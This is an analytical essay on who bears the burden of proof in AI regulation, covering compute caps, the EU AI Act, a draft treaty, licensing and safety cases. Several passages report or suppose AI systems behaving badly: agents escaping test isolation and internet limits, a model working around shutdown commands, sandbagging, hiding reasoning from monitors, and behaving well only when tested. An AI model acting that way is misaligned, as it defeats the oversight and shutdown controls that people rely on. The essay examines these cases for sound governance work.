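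A tolerance for error can also be abused. A developer planning a run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP could declare 10^24 and stay within the 30 per cent margin, so a cap of 10^24 would in practice become a cap of 1.3 × 10^24. Drafters should say what the 30 per cent is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the true total, a developer could declare 8 × 10^23 for a run of up to 1.14 × 10^24.

A developer can control compute during a run. A regulator can therefore approve the run on condition that it stops when a meter reaches 10^24, and the accuracy of the original estimate then hardly matters. Both designs include mechanisms for this. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors continuously verify chip use and rerun declared work to check it. Under Keep the Future Human, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on their activity.

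A meter can fail, so the law also needs a presumption about gaps in the record. It could treat every unmetered hour as an hour of training at full speed unless the developer shows otherwise. At the speed the MIRI draft gives for the H100, a cluster of 1,000 of these chips performs at most about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If the meter recorded 8 × 10^23 FLOP over the rest of the run, a two-day gap would leave the run legal, but a three-day gap would put it over the cap. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to keep the meter working.

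### Three ways to place the burden

Under the EU AI Act, the burden of proof shifts to the developer when a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and the model counts as posing systemic risk. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

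The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. If it can't demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the arguments and the classification stands. The provider therefore carries the burden of persuasion, whereas under the American Rule 301 it would only have to produce some evidence.

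The provider also bears the risk of delay, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. According to the European Commission, if it accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, and if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. A provider that stops complying while it waits therefore risks being in breach for that period if its arguments are rejected.

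Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must show that a model poses systemic risk. It can classify the model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

There appears to be no public record of a provider trying to rebut the presumption. But a provider could have tried and failed without outsiders noticing, because the Commission only has to publish a list of the models it classifies, not the arguments it rejects. Providers have also had little incentive to try, since the Commission could not impose fines for breaches of these duties until August 2026.

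Attempts may become more common, because the test is relative. GPT-4 passed the threshold in 2023 but no longer ranks among the most advanced models, and the developer of a similar model today could support its case with ordinary test scores. Proving directly that a model poses no systemic risk would be much harder. The Commission's duty to adjust the threshold as technology develops should make such cases rarer.

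Developers can also rebut a compute presumption when the question is narrow enough. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines make an exception for a model that meets both conditions but is competent only at transcribing speech. A few hours of testing should be enough to show that a model is this limited.

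Keep the Future Human places a lighter burden on developers in its liability proposal. Anyone who builds or runs a highly general, capable and autonomous system would be strictly liable for the harm it does, even if nobody had been careless. Several safe harbours would return a developer to the ordinary rules on fault. Most of them require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. For the compute safe harbour, the developer "must just supply credible estimates" of its training compute and maximum inference speed.

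Such a low standard is tolerable because the safe harbour's limit would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training. If a developer estimated 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 30 per cent higher, it would be 1.04 × 10^26, about a tenth of the 10^27 cap. The same error would matter much more if there were no tier between legal and banned training.

The proposal leaves open who decides whether an estimate is credible, and who bears the burden of proof if a victim later disputes it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Schaffer that defendants may bear the burden of persuasion on matters that amount to exemptions. A developer in an American court might therefore have to prove that its estimate was right, after relying for years on a rule that seemed to require only a credible one. The legislature could prevent this surprise by stating either that an honest estimate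 made by an approved method is enough or that the developer bears the risk of error.

Scher and colleagues use the harshest presumption. Under Article II(2)(a) of their draft, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The article gives no way to rebut this. A hospital group that trained an unauthorised model for reading scans with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would count as trying to build superintelligence, even if it could prove the model did nothing else. It could have avoided this by applying for an exception beforehand, since the technical body can authorise exceptions for medical technology.

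Under the presumption, an accuser does not have to prove intent, which would be very hard because anyone building superintelligence in secret would claim to be building something else. But an innocent violator also loses its best defence, in a regime that allows military action against violators. A drafter could reduce this risk by keeping the presumption for the decision to stop a run and allowing a rebuttal before any punishment. An innocent hospital would then lose its training run but could still avoid sanctions.

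Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, but the wording also does not specify whether an unapproved run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP breaks "the limits" in the relevant article or only its procedures. If it breaks the limits, five weeks of unauthorised training on sixteen H100 chips would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Bans that depend on the outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and define it by what it might do, such as cause human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a rule can't take effect until the damage is done, when nobody is left to enforce it. It recommends banning the steps that lead to that outcome, just as arms control limits test explosions, missile range and the quantity of plutonium.

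The argument goes slightly too far, since many laws forbid creating a risk. A prosecutor can charge a drunk driver who hasn't crashed, but thousands of earlier crashes show that drunk driving is dangerous. No such record exists for superintelligence. Before the outcome, an accuser can offer only a prediction, the developer can offer a more optimistic one, and whoever has the burden of persuasion will probably lose. The ban could therefore hardly ever be enforced if the state had that burden, and it could cover almost any ambitious project if developers had it.

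Scher and colleagues' draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, something no inspector could establish by testing. The presumption in Article II(2)(a) replaces the question of capability with two that inspectors can answer: whether a training run exceeded the limits and whether anyone authorised it.

The critique objects to relying on compute limits alone because company lawyers will look for ways around them. The post suggests thresholds based on a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. These thresholds track the danger more directly, but a regulator can test for them only late in training or afterwards. A drafter therefore needs compute limits to determine who may start training and capability tests to determine who may continue.

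A ban can't be enforced until someone writes its legal definition, but a campaign slogan doesn't have to contain that definition, as one reader rightly replied in *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*. Campaigners for an American ban on assault weapons, for example, used a short name for a law that defined its terms in detail, down to ammunition magazines that hold more than ten rounds.

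### Accusations between states

A government that suspects another of cheating usually can't see the evidence. Scher and colleagues would deal with part of this problem by requiring countries to gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in declared facilities. Doubt there would count against the operator, who must switch off the chips if the technical body can't verify that they aren't doing forbidden work. A chip that a country describes as broken would still count as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

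Outside declared facilities, the accuser must start the process. Under Article XI, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Article X requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, which could presumably be a whistleblower's report combined with unexplained electricity demand.

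The Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. The draft doesn't require an accused member to stand aside, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, however good the information. Either could also block an inspection in a third country. If both approve an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

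Article XII covers the use of force and other "protective actions", such as sabotaging computers or seizing chips. It requires "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. A single state may then act, although it should try milder measures such as sanctions first unless time is short. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, so the acting state is the first to judge its own evidence. Scher and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that no agreement can stop a state from protecting itself, and that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence.

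The draft defines neither "credible information" nor "credible evidence", and leaves unclear whether the second is meant to be more demanding. It should be, because searching the wrong building wastes a few days and may expose some secrets, while bombing the wrong one could kill people and start a war.

The evidence a state needs depends on the breach. If it has credible evidence of an unauthorised training run above the cap, it can rely on the presumption in Article II(2)(a) that the run was aimed at building superintelligence. A hidden cluster of chips is probably the easiest breach to detect, but the presumption covers breaches of the training limits, not of the duty to declare chips. A state that found only hidden chips would therefore still need evidence that they were for building superintelligence.

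The later review is also weaker than it could be. The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it doesn't have to disclose its evidence to anyone. A drafter could require the state to submit its evidence to the Council when it acts, so that reviewers can judge what it knew at the time. The review would still be of little use against the United States or China, since a finding against either would probably need that country's consent.

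Older treaties use other voting rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection needs a vote to begin. Another version of the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a larger council that decides by majority. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on superintelligence by two MIRI researchers.

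| Agreement | Council members | Rule for an inspection | If the council splits evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members vote against it within 12 hours | Inspection |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 51 | Needs at least 30 votes in favour, with a decision due within 96 hours | No inspection |
| If Anyone Builds It | 15 | Needs a majority in favour | No inspection |
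| Scher and colleagues | 2 at first | Needs consensus | No inspection |

Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead even if 30 of the 41 members oppose it, so the accused needs more than 30 votes to block one. Under the test-ban rule, the accuser needs more than 29 of the 51 members to support an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars the accuser and the accused from the vote, and requires the accused to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

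The test-ban treaty combines the two methods. Supporters of an inspection must win the initial vote, when the evidence is thin. The burden then shifts to opponents, because after the inspectors send a progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

If the agreement by Scher and colleagues copied the chemical weapons rule, the United States and China would both have to abstain whenever one accused the other, leaving nobody to vote. Every inspection request would succeed, and only the limit of 20 a year would prevent abuse. That is workable in principle, since American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under yearly quotas. With the 15-member council, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes, which an accused country could get only if almost nobody found the accusation convincing.

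The error-cost rule favours letting inspections go ahead unless someone stops them, because a missed breach could be much worse than an unnecessary inspection. Governments may refuse to accept this rule, since a rival could use a false accusation to get inspectors into a military data centre. The chemical weapons treaty reduces this danger by letting the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and letting its council consider charging the accuser for an abusive request.

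No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several governments publicly accused others of breaking it. A formal accusation is politically risky, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and may appear to clear the accused. Drafters should therefore expect few formal accusations, even under a generous voting rule, and put more effort into routine monitoring that nobody has to request.

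## What a licence applicant must show

A licensing law can make a developer prove that its training run obeys the limits, or that the run and the model it produces are safe. The developer can prove compliance with records, because an inspector can read the code and the chip logs and count the operations. To prove safety, the developer has to predict what a model will do, often before the model exists.

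A licence that certifies only compliance with the limits is weak evidence that a model is safe. A training run can stay within every limit and still produce a model that helps people break into power stations, and a run above the cap might produce only a harmless weather forecasting model. Customers may still assume that a licensed model is safe. Drafters can reduce this confusion by requiring each licence to state what the authority checked.

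### An application under the MIRI draft

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Under Article IV, the Canadian government must report the run to the technical body before training starts. The company can't apply on its own behalf, so it can't train the model if the government won't file the report.

The applicant's report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Because the data may contain patient records or trade secrets, the technical body's staff get supervised access to it, on site or through a secure channel, and the system logs who looks at what. Inspectors may not take data away. The technical body can ask for any further documents, and it can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. The applicant's burden of production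 is therefore heavy, and one missing dataset may be enough for a refusal.

American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility then check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. If the Canadian engineers have invented a better training method, the run can't use it until the technical body adds it to the list, and either the United States or China can veto the addition. Reporting the method could also get the company into trouble, because the agreement restricts research into more capable AI, and Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence of restricted research. The engineers would then have a reason to hide methods the inspectors need to see. A drafter could let developers submit new methods for review without the submission counting against them.

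If both inspectors approve in writing, training can begin. The company may make small changes that the technical body approved beforehand, but it must report each one. It must also hand over checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the finished model if the technical body asks for them. Article IV doesn't require further approval before the company releases the model.

The company only has to show that its run is of the kind Scher and colleagues had in mind when they set the cap, not that the translation model is safe. They judged safety in advance for every run of this size, by setting the cap below the level at which they expect danger with the algorithms of 2025. The whitelist protects that judgement, because a much better algorithm could make a run of the same size more dangerous.

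The inspectors can still refuse for other reasons. Either inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications", and Article IV sets no standard or deadline for the decision and doesn't require an explanation. A Chinese inspector might refuse because she thinks the model is dangerous, doubts the FLOP estimate or knows that a Chinese firm sells a competing product, and the company couldn't tell which.

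Because both inspectors must agree, the stricter one effectively sets the standard of proof. If the American inspector accepts a 90 per cent probability that the run obeys the limits and the Chinese inspector requires 99 per cent, the company has to reach 99. Even if they apply the same standard, two inspectors will refuse more often than one. Suppose each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of acceptable runs and wrongly approves 10 per cent of unacceptable ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they refuse 19 per cent of acceptable runs (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) but approve only 1 per cent of unacceptable ones (0.1 × 0.1). That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrongful approval is much worse than a wrongful refusal.

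The missing standard may be deliberate. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to distrust each other and want each to be able to satisfy itself, which a veto without reasons allows. But a drafter could keep the veto and require the inspector to choose from listed grounds, such as an incomplete report, an unlisted technique or an estimate too close to the cap.

The technical body can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exception. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or give runs between the two thresholds a "presumption of approval" from the technical body.

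The Director-General judges the safety of a whole activity, and the draft doesn't specify what evidence he needs. A company could train a very large general model and call it medical technology because doctors will use it. A drafter could require the applicant to show that its model can do little outside its field, which is much easier to test than whether the model is safe.

The presumption may also fail to help the people it is meant for. Read literally, it binds the technical body, but a run needs approval from inspectors who represent the United States and China, and they remain free to refuse. If the drafters want the presumption to help a hospital, they should require inspectors to approve an excepted run unless the inspectors can show a stated ground for refusal.

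### Proving little before training and more before release

Keep the Future Human requires most of the proof after training. In Aguirre's middle tier, a developer only has to register the training run. In the next tier up, the developer has to persuade officials that its safety and security plan is good enough. The safety case comes later, when the developer wants to release the system, and has to show that the risk of major harm is "below authorized levels".

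This order makes sense because the developer can test a finished model. It works less well if the harm happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that a developer shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone. A developer required only to register its run would not have had to prove anything about its containment.

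The proposal leaves the authorised level of risk blank. It also requires approval from national authorities "wherever the model can be used". A company that sells access in 30 countries would need 30 approvals, and a refusal would keep it out of one country. If the company instead lets anyone download the model, people can use it everywhere, so one country's refusal could arguably block the release worldwide.

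An earlier version of the tiers required stronger proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before Aguirre's essay, proposed that national authorities audit systems that are strong in one trait. Developers of systems strong in two would have to quantify the risk, much as nuclear operators do. Developers of systems strong in all three would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof would have to show, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off.

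Nobody can currently prove that about a large neural network, and the Future of Life Institute calls such networks "unverifiable black-box" systems. It hopes that AI will soon write software that comes with its own proofs. Until then, its top-tier licence is in practice a ban on building top-tier systems from neural networks. Keep the Future Human asks for a safety case "guaranteeing" that the risk is bounded and doesn't mention formal verification, but an official who read "guaranteeing" strictly could impose the same ban in practice.

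| Rule | What the applicant proves before training | What it proves before release |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The run obeys the limits | Nothing further under Article IV |
| Keep the Future Human, strong in two traits | Nothing, but it registers the run | The risk of major harm is below a set level |
| Keep the Future Human, strong in all three | Its safety and security plan is adequate | The same bound, "guaranteed", and set specifications |
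| Future of Life Institute, strong in all three | Its safety and security plan is adequate | A mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and think that AI companies and their regulators could use them too.

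Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and offers low test scores as evidence. It might argue that the tests cover the hardest steps in making such a weapon, that the testers did everything they could to get good answers out of the model, and that an amateur who gets stuck on any of those steps will fail. If a reviewer shows that the testers gave up after an afternoon, the low scores no longer support the claim. Without the argument, she couldn't tell which scores matter.

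Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer can use into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried or someone misused it.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause one, but safeguards such as isolation and monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
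- **Deference:** for much more powerful systems, AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

Inability is the simplest argument to make, but it stops working as models improve. In sample safety cases from 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a hypothetical model whose results on tests of dangerous skills were too strong for its developers to rule out a catastrophe. They also couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Once that is possible, low scores are weak evidence of inability, and the developer has to rely on control or trustworthiness.

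Control has the advantage that people can test a safeguard by attacking it. The results last only until a more capable model arrives, since a sandbox that held one model may not hold the next. Trustworthiness is the hardest to show, because a deceptive model and an honest one may behave identically when watched. Developers have tried to get round this by reading a model's written reasoning, but Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors.

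*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI developers use safety cases, drawing on safety assurance, the field that developed them in older industries. It works through an example about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal that would require proof earlier than Aguirre's tiers do. A week before, OpenAI had paused some of its own training because an agent had got round its internet restrictions. Under the proposal, developers would have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational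 north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run. The training team documents how it discourages bad behaviour, isolates the model and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the team's case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI plans to pause the affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

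The team that wants to train therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and by default the run doesn't go ahead. As in the MIRI draft, each reviewer has a veto and the guidelines don't appear to set a standard of proof. But OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. It named two bodies that review or oversee these decisions, its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

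The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that carrying out the whole list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing known risks and dealing with each in turn, because a team can do everything on the list and still miss a danger that nobody thought to add. This is a fair criticism of the guidelines as proof of safety, and a good reason to treat them as conditions a developer must meet before it can argue that its model is safe.

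According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, OpenAI has since suggested industry-wide rules under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive capability threshold before going further. The proposal does not specify where the thresholds lie or what a developer must do to pass them, which a legislature would most need to know.

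### Reviewing a safety case

In the example at the start, a company's model worked around a shutdown command twice in several thousand test runs. Suppose the company applies for a licence to release the model and claims that it won't cause serious harm while working unattended on customers' computers. The company argues that the model almost always obeys shutdown commands, that a separate switch will stop the model if it doesn't, and that a monitoring program will alert staff to anything odd.

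A reviewer should begin with the wording of the claim. "Unattended" could mean for an hour or a month, and a customer's computer might hold holiday photographs or run a payroll. Unless the company specifies these things, the reviewer can't tell whether the evidence fits the claim.

She should then ask whether the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited use. If each shutdown test lasted ten minutes, the results reveal little about a model that works for days.

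A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would produce almost the same record as an obedient one. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether a model changes its behaviour when it notices it is being tested. If the applicant has no such measurements, its thousands of successful runs are weaker evidence than they seem.

The reviewer also needs to know who tried to defeat the switch and the monitor, because outsiders can find holes in safeguards that satisfy the developer. Singh describes one such case in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Reuters, 23 October 2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. Singh doesn't say how serious the vulnerabilities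 were, and the two groups were testing a system rather than reviewing a complete safety case, which outsiders have rarely done in public.

Finally, she should ask whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose the model ignores a shutdown command in 1 task out of 1,000, the switch fails 1 time in 100 and the monitor misses 1 incident in 100. If these failures are independent, all three occur together in 1 task out of 10 million. But a model that can disable the switch may also be able to fool the monitor. If the monitor misses half the incidents in which the switch has failed, the figure rises to 1 in 200,000. For a company whose customers run a million tasks a day, uncontrolled incidents would rise from one every ten days to five a day, on average.

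The reviewer should probably refuse a licence on this evidence. The company can't explain the two incidents, so it can't show that the model is obedient, and it hasn't shown that the switch and the monitor would work against a model that resists them. The company could then apply to run the model on isolated machines with a technician in the room, where the model's obedience matters much less. A safety case applies to a particular setting, so an applicant can narrow the setting until its evidence is good enough. The licence must then restrict the applicant to that setting, because the safety case no longer applies if a customer connects the machine to the internet.

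### The applicant controls the evidence

The applicant writes the safety case, runs most of the tests and chooses which results to include, so a determined company could comply with a documentation rule and still mislead the reviewer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for outsiders to verify their claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned. Robinson said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules to its culture.

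A regulator can rely less on the company by examining the model itself. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors see the code and data, and the technical body can demand copies of the model. Aguirre's second tier requires independent audits in which testers attack the system with and without access to its internal workings. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, so an investigator could later compare them with the company's reports. A law should also require applicants to list every relevant test they ran, including abandoned ones. Otherwise a company could run twenty tests and submit only the best three.

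Someone still has to appoint and pay the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that one frontier developer's policy blueprint assumes a new market of private assessors, and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. Private assessors who depend on those few labs for income would have good reason to be lenient. A government office avoids that conflict but has to hire scarce experts, and if it can't, its reviewers may rely on the applicant's explanations.

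These measures matter less if the applicant only has to prove that it obeys the limits, because inspectors can check a FLOP count directly. This is an advantage of the MIRI approach, though it comes from requiring applicants to prove less.

### Large companies can afford the proof

Requiring proof from licence applicants may protect the companies that already dominate the industry. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. A small company might run out of money during such a pause.

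Some costs of proof, such as the computing power for monitoring a run, are lower for smaller runs. Others are fixed, which makes them harder for a small company to bear. If a safety case costs 5 million dollars in staff, tests and legal advice, however large the model, it adds 50 per cent to the cost of a run worth 10 million dollars but only 1 per cent to one worth 500 million.

Both designs exempt the smallest developers, but a company can quickly outgrow the exemptions. Sixteen chips, which cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025, could reach MIRI's approval threshold in a week. A company that passes the threshold bears the full cost, even if it is still much smaller than OpenAI.

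The error-cost rule doesn't support a lower standard for smaller companies, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever built it. It would be better to make proof cheaper for them. The regulator could run standard tests at a subsidised price, and let a small company that builds on an approved model reuse the parts of the original safety case that still apply. A company that changes the model's behaviour would have to redo the parts about behaviour, but it could probably keep the part about, say, data centre security.

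### Refusing without reasons

At least in the United States, an agency that refuses a licence without giving reasons risks a lawsuit and will have trouble defending its decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, generally requires an agency to give brief grounds when it denies an application, and courts can overturn decisions they find arbitrary.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to accept a licensing system for AI models if Congress creates it by statute. They consider due-process objections negligible, but advise lawmakers to define what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. In American law, a person can demand a fair procedure before losing something only if the law entitles them to it. A developer who meets the listed conditions has a strong claim to a licence if the statute requires the agency to grant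 one, but a much weaker claim if officials simply "may withhold approval", as in the MIRI draft. Such vague wording protects the government from due-process lawsuits but makes its decisions easier to challenge as arbitrary.

Free speech law could matter more, because it might reverse the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a system in which a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and that a court must be able to decide quickly. If judges treated the release of a model the same way, the government would have to justify each refusal, instead of the developer having to justify its application.

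Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, is unlikely to defeat a licensing law. In their view it probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers set during training. Even if it does cover the model, they expect courts to allow licensing that has proper procedural safeguards. The law is unsettled, however, because the main challenge never produced a binding precedent. In that case, a federal district court sided in 1996 with Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a licence before he could publish an encryption program. A drafter who wants to be safe should include a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a prompt appeal, which are worth having even if no court requires them.

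Under the MIRI draft, one of the two officials who can refuse an American company works for China, and an American court can't order a Chinese inspector to explain herself. The company would have to sue the American agency that enforces her decision, and that agency might not know why she refused. Congress could make a foreign inspector's refusal a sufficient ground, which would be simple but would leave the company with no remedy against a refusal made for commercial reasons. Alternatively, the agreement could require every inspector to give written reasons to the technical body, with a shorter version for the applicant if the full one would reveal military secrets or explain how to build something dangerous.

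## What a regulator must show to halt work

Once a developer has its licence, the burden of proof falls on the regulator. Suppose the Canadian company with the translation model is a month into training when someone at the technical body becomes concerned about a checkpoint. The run continues unless the technical body can justify stopping it.

A tripwire clause determines how hard that is. It has to answer four questions:

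- What must someone show: a capability, a behaviour or a level of risk?
- Who must show it?
- How convincing must the evidence be?
- Who must show what before work resumes?

The existing texts cover the last question least, although it may matter most to the developer. Suppose a regulator stops the model that twice worked around a shutdown command. If she has to justify the halt again every month, the company will soon resume work, because she isn't gaining new evidence. But the company may never be able to resume if it first has to explain the two incidents.

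### A pause for "worrisome" behaviour

Under Article IV(2)(e) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can pause a licensed run if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body "deems it safe" for the run to continue.

The regulator has a light burden of proof here. The draft doesn't define "worrisome", "indicates" is a low standard, and the technical body judges its own evidence. That may be reasonable for a pause, which officials can undo.

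In practice, a pause shifts the developer's burden from proving compliance to proving safety. Suppose a model in training begins to write working attack code, and the engineers trace this to a batch of security manuals in the data and remove them. Even with the cause removed, the run can't resume until the technical body considers it safe, whereas the licence only required it to obey the limits. The draft doesn't formally ask the developer to prove anything, but the technical body has no reason to change its mind without evidence, and the developer has most of it.

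The technical body can also pause a "class of training runs". This makes sense if the fault lies in a technique that several developers use. But a company whose own run shows nothing odd would have nothing to rebut. A drafter could require the technical body to name the feature that the runs share, and let a developer resume by showing that its run lacks that feature.

Article III lets the United States and China each veto any decision of the technical body. If the technical body pauses an American run, the American government can veto the pause, however good the evidence. If the pause stands and the technical body later decides that the run is safe, China can veto the restart. A drafter could bar a government from vetoing the pause of a run on its own territory, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the accused country out of the vote on an inspection.

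To halt a run for exceeding a compute limit, a government has to prove only the run's FLOP count, not that the run is dangerous. Under Article IV(2)(g), a government that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval.

Article III also lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the Council's two members can block approval. If engineers discovered a way of using an approved technique that got three times as much out of each operation, he could immediately cut the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and would then have thirty days to persuade both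 governments to keep it there. The draft leaves open whether a run that has already reached 5 × 10^23 FLOP must stop, and whether he may issue the same change again on day 31.

A pause has no such time limit. The Director-General could arguably treat every run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP as a class and pause them all instead of lowering the cap. The effect on developers would be much the same, but the pause would continue unless a government vetoed it, whereas the lower cap would lapse unless both governments approved it. Pauses of whole classes therefore need a time limit too, or the Director-General could use them to avoid the thirty-day limit.

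### Convinced of safety, or sure of danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when development must stop. The institutes would set a compute threshold and periodically examine every model above it during development, with some access to its internal workings.

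The clause contains two different tests. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states must pause development if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", which puts the burden on the institutes. The institutes could not be convinced that the model with the shutdown problem is safe, but they also could not determine that it is unacceptably dangerous, so development would presumably continue with their doubts unresolved.

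The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, summarises the treaty as a pause when institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. That favours the narrower reading. If the authors want the wider one, they could write that development pauses unless the institutes are convinced.

The ambiguity reflects a dispute that Scholefield and colleagues describe in their review of earlier proposals. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and wants tests that would persuade anyone. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create biological weapons. Such a trial might take months, during which the developer would continue its work. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", ideally by showing how a system reaches its conclusions, though they acknowledge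 that nobody can do this yet. A strict version of their rule would stop every large model.

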